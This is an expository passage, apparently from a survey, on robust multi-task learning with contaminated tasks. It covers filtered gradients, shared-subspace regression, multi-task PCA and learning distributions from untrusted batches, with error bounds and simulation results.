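For regression and classification tasks, which have no sample mean to filter, Tian and colleagues filter the tasks' gradients. The gradient of task j is the vector ∇f_j(θ), which gives the slope of the task's loss at θ in each coordinate. It is an average over the task's n samples, so when clean tasks are alike, their gradients at any given θ scatter around a common value with a variance of order 1/n in each direction. The filter treats each of the m tasks' gradients as one data point.

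Let g(θ) be the filtered mean of ∇f_1(θ), …, ∇f_m(θ). The algorithm keeps a global estimate θ and an estimate θ_j for each task. In every round it moves the global estimate against the filtered gradient, with step size η:

θ ← θ − η g(θ).

Each task then takes a step of its own, using a compromise between its own gradient and the filtered one:

g_j(θ_j) = g(θ_j) + soft(∇f_j(θ_j) − g(θ_j)), and θ_j ← θ_j − η g_j(θ_j).

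Here soft(·) is the soft thresholding that ARMUL uses, at level λ. A task whose gradient is within λ of the filtered gradient uses the filtered gradient. Any other task uses its own gradient, moved by λ towards the filtered one.

For Gaussian means, the gradient of task j at θ is θ − x̄_j, where x̄_j is the task's sample mean, so filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the sample means. If β is the filtered mean, the global estimate converges to β, and the task estimates converge to those ARMUL would give with β as its centre. All of the improvement over ARMUL comes from this change of centre, because the filter removes most of the bad tasks that could pull it. When 40 tasks are displaced by 10 in one direction, the filter removes practically all of them, and the centre's error falls to about 0.053. With λ = 1.5, the estimates for the 360 clean tasks merge at that centre and so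 have the same error, compared with 0.17 under ARMUL with the same λ. The displaced tasks still have an error of about 1.8 if they are genuine outliers rather than contaminated tasks.

The safety guarantee also holds here, because g_j never differs from the task's own gradient by more than λ, however badly the filter fails. For Gaussian means, the estimate therefore stays within λ of the task's own sample mean. The theorem sets λ to a constant times √(d log(mn)/n), where the logarithm multiplies d instead of being added to it. In the running example, λ is 3.3 without the constant, compared with 1.03 for ARMUL's formula, so the proved guarantee is looser. In practice, Tian and colleagues choose λ separately for each task by cross-validation.

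### Estimating the expected covariance

The filter requires knowing how much the clean points should vary. This is a serious obstacle when there is only one dataset. The original 2016 filter assumes an identity covariance, and *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022), which develops a related spectral method, takes the covariance matrix as an input. Estimating the covariance from the same contaminated points is harder than the original problem of estimating the mean.

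Multi-task data offer a way around this because each task supplies n sample gradients, not only their average. That average is the task's gradient, and the spread of the sample gradients around it shows how noisy it is. Dividing their sample covariance matrix by n therefore gives an estimate, Σ̂_j, of the covariance of the task's gradient, without comparing the task with any other.

One task's estimate is crude. With 100 samples in 100 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂_j is about 0.04, although the true variance is 0.01 in every direction. Averaging over the 360 clean tasks, with 36,000 samples between them, brings every direction within about 10% of the truth. Since bad tasks can report any covariance they like, Tian and colleagues first discard tasks whose matrices look unusual:

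1. Measure the distance between Σ̂_j and Σ̂_k for every pair of tasks, as the largest difference in variance over all directions.
2. Set a cutoff at the quantile that equals the proportion of pairs in which both tasks are clean. For ε = 0.1 this proportion is about 81%.
3. Keep every task that is within the cutoff of at least a quarter of all tasks, and average the matrices of the tasks kept.

The cutoff cannot exceed the largest distance between two clean tasks, because the clean pairs alone fill the quantile. In the running example, a task needs 100 neighbours within the cutoff. There are only 40 bad tasks, so a bad task can qualify only if its matrix is close to those of many clean tasks.

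This procedure scores tasks and discards the worst, which is just the kind of method that loses accuracy in high dimension. Bad tasks can report matrices that are at an ordinary distance from the clean ones but all exaggerate the variance in the same direction. They can raise the average there by about (ε/n)[√(d/n) + d/n], and the filter will then tolerate that much extra variance. The damage to the final estimate is limited, because an error τ in the expected variance allows a shift of only √(ετ). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

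(ε/√n) [ (d/n)^¼ + (d/n)^½ ],

which appears as an extra term in the error bounds.

Within-task samples also can't show how much the clean tasks differ from one another. These differences add to the variance of the gradients, so the threshold has to allow for them. Let h be the root-mean-square distance of the tasks' true means from their average. If all the differences lie along one direction, they add h² to the variance there, and a shift of √ε h caused by bad tasks can go undetected. With h = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, this shift is 0.095, almost as much as the penalty methods lose. If the differences are spread evenly over 100 directions, they add only 0.0009 to the variance in each, which leaves little room for an undetected shift. The differences in Tian and colleagues' simulations are evenly spread, which favours the filter, but their bound covers both cases.

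### Error bounds

The global parameter θ* minimises the average expected loss over all m tasks. For Gaussian means it is the average of the true means, including those of the contaminated tasks before anybody tampered with their data. Let h_j be the distance of task j from θ*. After a number of rounds of order log(mn), and up to logarithmic factors, Tian and colleagues prove that the error of the global estimate is at most of order

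E = √(d/(mn)) + ε/√n + √ε h + (ε/√n) [ (d/n)^¼ + (d/n)^½ ],

and the error of each clean task is at most of order

min{ E + h_j, √(d/n) }.

They also prove lower bounds that contain every term in E except the last. The term √ε h was not in the earlier lower bound, and no method can avoid it. Suppose that a fraction ε of the tasks appear to have means shifted by h/√ε from the others, all in the same direction. If these tasks are uncontaminated, the average of the true means is √ε h away from the mean of the other tasks. If they are contaminated and all the true means are equal, that distance is 0. The data look the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least √ε h/2 in one of them. In the running example with 40 tasks displaced by 10, the global parameter is 1.0 away from the other tasks in the first case and 0 away in the second.

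For a participant who wants only its own parameter, the separate h_j improve on a single δ. Suppose h is 0.3. A clean task at the average has a bound of 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.095 + 0.02, or about 0.18, while a task 0.3 from the average has a bound of 0.48. The bound for ARMUL with δ = 0.3 is 0.45 for both. These numbers omit constants, so the small difference between 0.48 and 0.45 is not meaningful. Filtering therefore helps little when a task's own difference from the average is larger than the contamination error.

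If n is at least d, the expression in square brackets is at most 2, so the extra term has the same order as ε/√n. If d is larger than n, the extra term is still smaller than the pooling error √(d/(mn)) when n is at least of order ε²m. The upper and lower bounds therefore match, up to logarithms, when n is at least of order min(d, ε²m). In the running example, d = 100 and ε²m = 4, so n = 100 satisfies both conditions.

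The table gives the bounds for identical clean tasks with ε = 0.1 and n = 100.

| Setting | Single-task learning | Shared-centre penalty | Filtered gradients | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 100, m = 400 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| d = 100, m = 40,000 | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| d = 4, m = 400 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.02 |
| d = 10,000, m = 40,000 | 10 | 1.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The last row is outside the optimal regime because n = 100 is below both d = 10,000 and ε²m = 400. In that row, the filter's bound is three times the lower bound but still less than a fifth of the bound for the shared-centre penalty. With four parameters, filtering gains almost nothing, so the simpler method is probably the better choice.

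### The need to know ε

ARMUL's penalty level depends only on the noise, but the filter uses ε to decide how many tasks are candidates for removal, to set the cutoff for the covariance matrices, and to compute τ. The formula for τ also contains h, which is as hard to determine from the data as δ. The method is therefore not strictly adaptive, although the per-task threshold λ does not depend on ε or h. Tian and colleagues choose τ by five-fold cross-validation over nine values from 0.05 to 10, which their theorem does not cover.

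ε need only be an upper limit, and setting it higher than necessary raises the bound fairly little. In the running example, using 0.2 instead of 0.1 raises the bound from 0.08 to 0.11.

Setting ε too low is more dangerous. Suppose the user enters 0.05 when 40 of the 400 tasks are bad. The covariance cutoff then moves from the 81st percentile of the pairwise distances to the 90th, past the share of pairs that contain only clean tasks. An adversary can give 22 of the bad tasks the same enormous variance along some direction and the other 18 an even larger variance. This raises the cutoff enough to admit the 22, whose matrices inflate the expected variance along that direction as much as the adversary wants. The filter then detects no excess there and stops without removing any of the 40 bad tasks, so the global estimate could be arbitrarily far off. Clean tasks would keep their safety guarantee,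 since soft thresholding doesn't depend on ε, but they would lose the gain from sharing.

### Conditions on the model and the cost of computing

Tian and colleagues assume local strong convexity, as ARMUL's theorem does, so that accurate gradients lead to accurate parameter estimates. They require the curvature to be between 1/L and L for some constant L. The starting point must be inside the region around the true parameter where this holds, and the tasks' true parameters must be close enough together for their regions to overlap. For Gaussian means, the bounds hold everywhere with L = 1, so any starting point works.

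For other models the theorem's constants can be large. If L is 10, the theorem's fastest step size takes about 28,000 rounds to halve the initial error, and the final error can be about 20 times the error in the gradients. Real runs converge much faster, and Tian and colleagues used 500 global rounds, starting from zero. The accuracy of the filtered gradient does not depend on convexity, and they suggest the approach may extend to non-convex losses.

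The gradients must also have light tails at every θ in the region. Logistic regression satisfies this because its residuals lie between −1 and 1. Linear regression may not, because a sample's gradient is the product of its covariates and its residual, and if both are Gaussian, the product has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Tian and colleagues' sufficient conditions for linear regression imply a fixed limit on the length of the covariate vector. They also require the covariates to vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which makes the average squared length grow in proportion to d, so the two requirements conflict when d is large. Heavier tails would probably add only logarithmic factors, and the method did well in simulations of linear regression with many Gaussian covariates, but the stated theory does not cover that case.

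Differences in covariates can also increase h, even when tasks have the same parameters, because the theorem defines h by comparing gradients throughout the region, not only at the true parameters. Suppose two tasks have the same single coefficient, but the covariate has a mean square of 1 in one task and 2 in the other. Their expected gradients agree at the true coefficient, but at a distance of 1 from it they are 1 and 2, so the tasks count as different under the theorem. If the covariates have the same distribution in every task, h depends only on differences between the parameters.

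Each removal requires the top eigenvector of a d × d matrix. With 40 bad tasks there may be about 60 removals per round, so 500 global rounds could require 30,000 eigenvectors. Comparing the covariance matrices of 400 tasks involves 79,800 pairs, and Tian and colleagues save time by updating the covariance estimate only every tenth round. The individual steps can take even more computation, because each task needs the filtered gradient at its own current estimate. If all 400 estimates differ, each round requires computing every task's gradient at 400 points and running the filter 400 times. Tasks that stay merged with the global estimate can share one run. Tian and colleagues therefore find the global estimate first, start every task from it and run only 100 rounds of individual steps.

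### Comparison with depth estimators

The Tukey median requires neither ε nor an expected covariance. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest number of sample means on one side of any hyperplane through it. For Gaussian means, its error is of order √(d/(mn)) + ε/√n, without the extra term. But computing the depth of even one point exactly means searching over all directions, and known exact methods take time exponential in d.

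The filter examines one direction per removal, which standard eigenvector routines find in polynomial time. In the running example, the difference in accuracy is between 0.08 and 0.06. The Tukey median also estimates only a centre, so each task would still need something like soft thresholding to move its estimate from that centre towards its own data.

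## Learning a shared subspace when some tasks do not fit it

Filtering gives a more accurate common centre, but a centre helps only the tasks near it. The models for several hundred hospitals might all use the same five combinations of risk factors but weight them very differently. Their coefficient vectors would be far apart but would all lie in or near one five-dimensional subspace. Low-rank ARMUL uses this structure, but the proof of its gain does not cover contaminated tasks.

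### Coefficients in similar subspaces

In *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, Tian and colleagues study linear regression with such tasks. They write the coefficients of a clean task as

θ_j* = A_j z_j,

where A_j is a d × r matrix whose orthonormal columns span the task's own r-dimensional subspace, and z_j holds the task's r coordinates in it. All these subspaces lie within h of a central one with basis A:

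‖A_jA_jᵀ − AAᵀ‖ ≤ h for every clean task j.

The matrix A_jA_jᵀ projects any vector onto task j's subspace. The norm is the spectral norm, which for two such projections equals the sine of the largest angle between the subspaces. So h is 0 if the subspaces coincide, and it is at most 1. The remaining εm tasks can contain any data.

With r = 1, each subspace is a line. The coefficient vectors v, −v and 3v all lie on one line, although the distance between −v and 3v is four times the length of v. Averaging v and −v gives zero, which is no use for either task. But knowing the line reduces the number of parameters to estimate for each task from d to one.

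For larger r, the error has the same two parts as in low-rank ARMUL. Estimating a task's own r coordinates adds about √(r/n), and estimating the shared subspace, whose basis has dr entries, adds about √(dr/(mn)). The theorems require n to be at least a constant multiple of d + log m, so the running example's 100 samples per task are too few. With n = 1,000 and the same m = 400 and d = 100, single-task learning has an error of 0.32. If r = 5 and the coefficient vectors have length about one, the coordinates contribute 0.07 and the subspace 0.035, for a total of 0.11.

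The gain depends on the length of a task's coefficient vector. If the estimated subspace is off by a small angle φ, the estimate of a vector of length L can be off by φL, so tasks with small coefficients benefit most. Tian and colleagues simulated ten tasks whose coefficient vectors had lengths from 0.5 to 5. For the methods that learn a common subspace, the correlation between this length and a task's average error was about 0.98, while the error of separate regressions did not depend on length. The clean tasks' coefficient vectors must also together span all r directions of the subspace, as in the low-rank version of ARMUL.

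### Penalising the distance between subspaces

Tian and colleagues' first algorithm is a penalised form of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the parameters with the smallest average loss on the data. It has two steps:

1. Choose every A_j and z_j, together with the central basis A, to minimise Σ_j [ f_j(A_j z_j) + (λ/√n)‖A_jA_jᵀ − AAᵀ‖ ], with λ proportional to √(r(d + log m)).
2. For each task separately, minimise f_j(θ) + (γ/√n)‖θ − Â_jẑ_j‖, where Â_jẑ_j is the result of step 1 and γ is proportional to √(d + log m).

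The penalty in step 1 compares the projections A_jA_jᵀ because a subspace has many bases. Rotating the columns of A_j within the subspace changes A_j but not A_jA_jᵀ. The distance between two subspaces never exceeds 1, so moving the central subspace can change a bad task's part of the objective by at most λ/√n, whatever the task's data.

Step 2 uses ARMUL's penalty with a fixed reference point, so the same safety guarantee holds for every task that follows a linear model, even if step 1 goes badly wrong.

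Step 1 is not a convex problem, so an optimiser may stop at a local minimum that is not the best one. If there are no bad tasks and λ is infinite, which forces all tasks to use the same subspace, Tian and colleagues prove that every local minimum has the same error bound as the best one. With bad tasks, they prove this only for local minima whose subspaces are fairly close to the true ones, and they conjecture that it holds for all local minima. Their experiments used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

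### Singular vectors of the separate estimates

The second algorithm avoids the difficult optimisation. If all the clean tasks share one subspace, the matrix with their true coefficient vectors as columns has rank r, and a singular value decomposition recovers the subspace exactly. The spectral method applies this decomposition to estimated coefficients:

1. Fit each task separately.
2. Shorten the longest estimates. If ε̄ is an upper limit on the bad-task fraction, find the length R that a fraction ε̄ of the estimates exceed, and scale those estimates down to length R.
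3. Put the m estimates side by side in a matrix B̂ and take its top r left singular vectors as the basis Â. Fit each task's r coordinates within this subspace.
4. Apply the same penalty as in step 2 of the penalised method, with the fit from step 3 as the reference point.

Without the shortening, one task with enormous coefficients could dominate the leading singular vector. The method needs a value for ε̄, and Tian and colleagues suggest a small constant such as 0.05 if no better value is available.

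The table gives the error bounds for a clean task, omitting constants and logarithms and assuming coefficient vectors of length about one. The spectral method's h term also assumes that the tasks' deviations from the central subspace spread fairly evenly over the directions outside it.

| Method | Error of a clean task | Upper limit on the error | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank ARMUL (no bad tasks) | r√(d/(mn)) + r/√n + rh | r√(d/n) | No |
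| Penalised | r√(d/(mn)) + r/√n + √r·h + εr^(3/2)√(d/n) | √(d/n) | No |
| Spectral | √(dr/(mn)) + √(r/n) + h + √(εr) | √(d/n) | Yes |
| Lower bound for any method | √(dr/(mn)) + √(r/n) + h + εr/√n | √(d/n) | – |

Without bad tasks, the spectral method's bound matches the lower bound. According to Tian and colleagues, no earlier algorithm had reached this rate, even for tasks that share exactly the same subspace. With bad tasks, neither method's bound matches the lower bound, and Tian and colleagues leave open which algorithm's would.

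The two contamination terms behave differently as n grows. In the penalised method, a bad task can pull on the central subspace by at most λ/√n, which shrinks with more data. In the spectral method, a bad task's influence depends on the length of its coefficient vector, which step 2 caps only at the length of a typical clean vector. The next table gives the bounds for m = 400, d = 100, r = 5 and h = 0.

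| n | Bad tasks | Single-task learning | Penalised | Spectral | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 0.034 |

In the running example, where 40 tasks are bad (ε = 0.1), neither method has a proved gain. The theorem for the penalised method requires ε to be below a constant times r^(−3/2), which is 0.089 for r = 5 even if the constant is 1. The spectral method requires ε to be below a constant times 1/r. With a single bad task, the spectral method's bound is lower than the single-task error at n = 1,000 but not at n = 10,000, because the single-task error falls as n grows and the √(εr) in the bound does not.

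A small example shows that this weakness is in the spectral method itself, not only in the proof. Suppose the 360 clean tasks have coefficient vectors of length one spread evenly over five directions, and v is one of them. The 40 bad tasks all have the vector (v + u)/√2, where u is a direction outside the subspace. These vectors also have length one, so step 2 does not change them. Even with unlimited data per task, the subspace spanned by the top five singular vectors tilts from v towards u by about 14.5 degrees, and a clean task with coefficients v has an error of 0.25 when estimated within that subspace. At n = 1,000 this is still better than fitting the task on its own data. At n = 10,000 it is much worse, and the final penalty has to bring the estimate back towards the task's own data. The bound √(εr) is 0.71 here, so it seems to overstate the tilt, which in this example is close to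 εr/2 when εr is small.

The penalised method's term has the same extra √d as the shared-centre penalties. Tian and colleagues report that, for a large family of penalties, no penalised method can remove this term's dependence on the dimension.

Both bounds also hold for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and for some non-linear regressions, but they require more samples. For generalised linear models, n must be at least a constant times r(d + log m), which is 530 in this example. For non-linear regression, n must be at least a constant times (d + log m)^(3/2), which is about 1,090.

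### Choosing the number of dimensions

Both algorithms take r as an input. When it is unknown, Tian and colleagues estimate it from the singular values of B̂/√m, using the same shortened estimates as the spectral method. Their estimate r̂ is the number of singular values that are at least

T₁√((d + log m)/n) + T₂R√ε̄,

where the two terms allow for noise and for bad tasks. In their experiments T₁ was 0.5 and T₂ was 0.25.

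With n = 1,000, m = 400, d = 100 and ε̄ = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.22. Five equally used directions give singular values of about 1/√5 = 0.45, while noise alone gives about 0.05, so the rule easily separates the directions from noise. With 20 equally used directions, the singular values would be 0.22, right at the threshold, and the rule could miss some directions.

By the theorem, r̂ equals r with high probability if h is small compared with the single-task error. If h is larger, a good estimate of r is unnecessary because joint learning cannot improve on the single-task rate. In simulations with 50 tasks, r̂ was very close to the true value of 5 or 10 when h was small, and both algorithms did about as well with r̂ as with the true r.

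### Simulations and activity recognition

Tian and colleagues first simulated 50 clean tasks with 100 or 150 samples, 30 to 80 covariates and r of 5 or 10, and varied h from 0 to 0.8. Forcing all tasks into one subspace reduced the error considerably when h was small but did worse than single-task learning when h was large. The penalised method, the spectral method and low-rank ARMUL also reduced the error at small h, and their errors were close to that of single-task learning at large h. With 100 samples and 80 covariates, the penalised method did better at small h than the spectral method, which depends on separate regressions that are inaccurate when n is close to d. Without the safety guarantee, the joint fit needs only about r + log m samples.

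They then tested 100 tasks, of which up to 10% were outliers. With only two outlier tasks, every method tested except the penalised and spectral ones did about as well as single-task learning or worse on the clean tasks. Low-rank ARMUL also did much worse than single-task learning on the outlier tasks. Its guarantee permits this because it limits the error only to r times the single-task rate. When 4% of the tasks were outliers, only the penalised and spectral methods kept improving as the number of tasks grew.

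These outliers were fairly easy to handle. Their coefficients were independent and uniform between −3 and 3, so their vectors were about four or five times as long as the clean ones and pointed in unrelated directions. The shortening step is well suited to such tasks. Tian and colleagues also gave the spectral method the true ε. The simulations included nothing like the 40 aligned vectors of ordinary length in the example above.

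The spectral method is much faster than the penalised method and ARMUL. With 190 tasks, those two each took around 500 seconds on one processor core, while all the other methods finished within about 30 seconds.

However, the penalised method was more accurate on real data. Tian and colleagues used all 561 variables in the smartphone recordings of 30 volunteers to distinguish walking or standing from sitting or lying. The table shows the average percentage of test samples misclassified for three assumed values of r.

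| Assumed r | Single-task learning | Pooling | Low-rank ARMUL | Penalised | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 2.12 | 1.33 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 15 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.50 |

At r = 5 the spectral method did worse than single-task learning, probably because five directions are too few for these data. The group LASSO, which has no protection against outlier tasks, misclassified 1.44%, slightly less than the spectral method at every r. Each volunteer had only about 140 to 205 training samples for the 561 variables, so the theorems do not apply to this experiment. Even if they did, the safety guarantee would allow a loss as large as the one at r = 5.

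### Keeping the contaminated directions

The spectral method goes wrong when bad tasks displace or tilt one of the r directions it keeps. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) avoids this by keeping more directions. Its method, RAS, fits each task separately and decomposes the matrix of estimates without shortening any of them. It keeps every direction with a singular value above a threshold τ, then fits each task within the resulting subspace and applies the usual final penalty. The threshold should be just above the noise. In practice, Huang and colleagues recommend C√((d + m)/(nm)), with C chosen by cross-validation, and used C = 2.5 in their experiments.

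In the example with 40 tasks at (v + u)/√2, two singular vectors lie in the plane of v and u, with singular values of about 0.49 and 0.19. The original spectral method keeps only the vector with the larger singular value, which is tilted away from v. At n = 1,000 the RAS threshold is 0.09, so RAS keeps both vectors. Together they span the plane, which includes v, so the tilt does no harm. RAS then has to estimate one extra coordinate per task, which raises the coordinate error from √(5/1,000) = 0.071 to √(6/1,000) = 0.077.

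RAS therefore never has to decide which directions belong to the clean tasks, so it does not need to know r or ε. It can even work when most tasks are bad, which would be impossible for a method that looks for the majority's centre. For h = 0 and vectors of length about one, the error of a clean task is at most of order

√(k/n) + √(dr/((1 − ε)mn)) + √(r/n),

up to logarithms, and never more than the order of √(d/n). Here k is the largest number of directions RAS might keep. It is at most r plus the number of directions the bad tasks' estimates span, and never more than d. The theorem allows any ε below 1, as long as the clean tasks' weakest direction still exceeds the threshold.

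The bound depends mainly on how many directions the bad tasks occupy. When n = 1,000 and 40 bad tasks are confined to five directions, k is 10 and the bound is 0.21. If 320 of the 400 tasks are bad but still occupy five directions, the bound rises only to 0.25. But if 40 bad tasks point in 40 unrelated directions, k is 45 and the bound is 0.32, the same as for single-task learning. An adversary who controls 100 tasks can point each one in a different direction and fill all 100 dimensions. This works even if there are 40,000 tasks in total, because RAS does not shorten the estimates and the adversary can make them as long as necessary. The result is then no worse than single-task learning, up to a constant, but sharing no longer improves on it.

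The experiments show the favourable side of this trade-off. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 tasks and raised the share of bad tasks from 0 to 80%. One setting had 150 samples and 80 covariates per task, with the clean and bad groups each occupying ten directions. Another had 100 samples and 50 covariates per task, with five directions for each group. The bad tasks' coordinates were ten times as large as those of the clean tasks. RAS beat single-task learning at every level of contamination. Once more than about 10% of tasks were bad, the subspace from the original spectral method gave higher error than single-task learning, and that method's final penalty brought the error back to about the single-task level.

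Short bad vectors caused a different problem for the original method. When more than half of the tasks were bad and their coordinates were a tenth the size of those of the clean tasks, the shortening step shrank all the clean estimates instead. RAS was unaffected. It kept only the r clean directions because the bad tasks' directions fell below its threshold.

In a harder test with 150 samples, 80 covariates and r = 5, the bad tasks could occupy up to 65 directions. RAS still did better than single-task learning, but its advantage shrank as bad tasks were added and it kept more of their directions. If it kept all 70 directions (5 shared and 65 from bad tasks), the coordinate error would be √(70/80), or 94%, of the single-task error.

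Huang and colleagues gave the original spectral method the true r and ε, so the comparison does not favour RAS in that respect. They left out the penalised method, which had done best on the smartphone recordings, and used only simulated data.

### Principal component analysis across tasks

In regression the subspace is a means to estimate coefficients, whereas in principal component analysis it is the goal. Liu and Weng consider m datasets and want the top K principal directions of each. If the columns of V_j are the true directions for task j, the clean tasks satisfy

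‖V_jV_jᵀ − VVᵀ‖_F ≤ δ

for some central V. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, so for K = 3 the distance can be at most √6 ≈ 2.4. The other tasks can contain any data.

Their procedure, MTL-PCA, treats each estimated subspace as a point and applies ARMUL to the points:

1. Each task computes its top K sample principal directions V̂_j and the projection matrix P̂_j = V̂_jV̂_jᵀ.
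2. A central server chooses matrices P_j and a centre P to minimise Σ_j [ ½‖P_j − P̂_j‖_F² + λ_j‖P_j − P‖_F ].
3. The final directions for task j are the top K eigenvectors of P_j.

Step 3 is necessary because a compromise between two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix. The optimisation in step 2 is convex, unlike the one in the penalised regression method above. It uses only the estimated directions from each task, so no data has to be shared.

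To compare this with what is possible, Liu and Weng use Gaussian data with a variance of 1 + σ in the K principal directions and 1 in all others. The single-task error is then about s = √((σ + 1)Kd/(σ²n)), and the largest error over the clean tasks is of order

s/√m + min(δ, s) + εs,

which has the same form as ARMUL's bound for a common centre. In the lower bound, the last term is smaller by a factor of √(Kd). The loss comes from the centre, which is a Huber estimate as before. For the average squared error over all tasks, MTL-PCA does reach the minimax rate up to logarithms, since the outlier tasks' own errors dominate there.

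In one simulation, 20 related tasks and 5 outlier tasks each had 1,000 samples and 100 variables, with K = 3 and σ = 10. The maximum error of MTL-PCA was lower than that of single-task analysis throughout, and smoothly approached it as δ grew. An alternative that picks similar tasks for each target did about as well as MTL-PCA at small δ but worse than single-task analysis at intermediate values, with its highest error near δ = 0.35. MTL-PCA still outperformed single-task analysis when Liu and Weng raised the number of outlier tasks to 25, more than half the total, although the theorem requires ε to be at most a quarter.

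The tasks in these simulations were equally noisy. When the signal strengths varied and δ was at least 0.2, setting each λ_j in proportion to an estimate of that task's noise gave a lower maximum error than using one λ for all tasks.

### A centre based on matrix depth

To remove the extra √(Kd), Liu and Weng replace the Huber centre with one based on depth, which the Tukey median uses for means and which they apply to covariance matrices. For any direction u, a candidate matrix Γ splits the tasks into those whose sample variance along u is at most uᵀΓu and those whose variance is larger. The depth of Γ is the smaller group's share of the tasks, minimised over all directions. The deepest matrix is therefore close to the median task's variance in every direction at once. Its top K eigenvectors give the centre, and soft thresholding then moves each task towards it, as in MTL-PCA.

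Earlier work on matrix depth considers a single dataset and counts individual samples. If we count whole tasks instead, contamination shifts the median much less. Suppose the true variance along u is 1, each task has 100 samples, and a tenth of the tasks have an enormous sample variance. A clean task's sample variance varies by only about 0.14 around 1, so the contaminated tasks raise the median by about 2%. Single squared values vary far more, and the same contamination would raise their median by 29%. In general, if each task's n samples are split into B groups and the groups are counted, the contamination error is proportional to ε√(B/n).

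Using few groups requires the clean tasks' whole covariance matrices to be similar, to within a relative difference of about √(B/n), while MTL-PCA requires only their principal subspaces to be close. Two hospitals whose data have the same principal directions but different variances along them could violate the covariance condition. The theorem also assumes elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian.

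The depth-based method reaches the minimax rate, up to a logarithm, when K and σ are bounded, but it is not always the better choice. The table gives the bounds, without constants and logarithms, for m = 400, n = 1,000, d = 100, K = 3, ε = 0.1 and identical clean tasks.

| Signal σ | Single-task analysis | MTL-PCA | Depth-based centre | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
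| 10 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.010 |

As the signal gets stronger, the bound for MTL-PCA keeps falling, but the bound for the depth-based method levels off. Liu and Weng attribute this partly to existing depth theory, in which the error depends on the full dimension d even when most of the variance lies in a few directions.

Computation is the larger obstacle, as it is for the Tukey median, and here the search is over covariance matrices instead of points. Liu and Weng's theorem describes the exact maximiser, but the existing iterative algorithm they use is not guaranteed to find it. They list finding a polynomial-time method with the optimal rate as an open problem for principal component analysis.

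The approximate algorithm nevertheless worked well in small simulations with 30 related tasks, 60 samples per task, 10 variables and σ = 1. With one group per task, its maximum error was lower than that of MTL-PCA for 5 to 20 Gaussian outlier tasks, but the difference nearly disappeared at 25. With heavy-tailed outliers, its error was lower for every number of outlier tasks tested, and the difference grew with that number. Treating every sample as its own group removed the advantage over MTL-PCA, as the theory predicts.

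Liu and Weng also applied both methods to the smartphone recordings of standing and lying down, and to images of handwritten characters from 25 writers. Each writer contributed 308 to 436 images of 784 pixels, and Liu and Weng estimated 30 directions per writer. The table shows the share of variation in held-out data that the estimated directions capture.

| Method | Activity, average | Activity, worst-off volunteer | Handwriting, average | Handwriting, worst-off writer |
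|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task analysis | 0.677 | 0.592 | 0.767 | 0.662 |
| Pooling | 0.683 | 0.535 | 0.747 | 0.643 |
| MTL-PCA | 0.696 | 0.621 | 0.776 | 0.658 |
| Depth-based centre | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.775 | 0.661 |

On the activity data, both methods improved the average and the result for the worst-off volunteer. The handwriting data varied more between tasks, and pooling made both measures worse. MTL-PCA and the depth-based method raised the average by about 0.01, but the worst-off writer did slightly better with single-task analysis. Liu and Weng suspect that a few unusual writers determine the worst-case result, since most of the others gained from sharing.

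## Learning distributions and classifiers from untrusted sources

An autocorrect system has to infer which word people meant by a given misspelling. Each person supplies only a few examples, typing habits differ slightly, and some accounts may belong to people who want to embarrass the company. Qiao and Valiant (2017) formalized this problem in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. There are d possible outcomes with unknown probabilities p, and each of m sources supplies a batch of n samples. In at least (1 − ε)m of the batches, the samples come from a distribution within δ of p. The other sources can send any data, and can choose it after seeing the clean batches.

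The goal is a single estimate of p, not one for each source. Qiao and Valiant measure both δ and the error in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. They prove that the smallest achievable error is of order δ + ε/√n, even with infinitely many sources. The contamination term, ε/√n, is the same as in the lower bound for Gaussian means.

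### Why grouping by source helps

Learning a distribution over two outcomes means estimating a coin's probability of heads. Suppose each source flips the coin once and 10% of the sources are bad. If the true probability is 0.45 and 95% of the bad sources report heads, the overall share of heads is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5. If the true probability is 0.55 and 5% of the bad sources report heads, the share is again 0.5. The data look the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

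Now suppose each source flips the coin 100 times. A clean source gets about 45 heads with the first coin and about 55 with the second, give or take 5. To make the two cases look alike, the bad sources would have to fill in the difference between the two histograms of head counts, which would take about 40% of the sources. With only 10%, they can hide a gap of about 1.4 heads, equivalent to coins with heads probabilities of 0.493 and 0.507, so the unavoidable error falls from 0.05 to 0.007.

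In general, bad sources can change the distribution of whole batches by about ε. If two distributions differ by a small amount a on single samples, they differ by order a√n on batches of n samples. The adversary can therefore hide a difference only if a is at most of order ε/√n. Adding sources makes the histogram of batches more precise, but bad sources still contribute the same fraction of the batches.

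Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm reduces the general problem to the case of coins. For each set S of outcomes, it counts how many of each source's samples fall in S and finds a probability for S that could explain all but a fraction of about 2ε of the histogram of counts. A linear program then finds a distribution that agrees with all these estimates. With d = 100 outcomes there are about 10³⁰ sets, so the algorithm is practical only when there are few outcomes.

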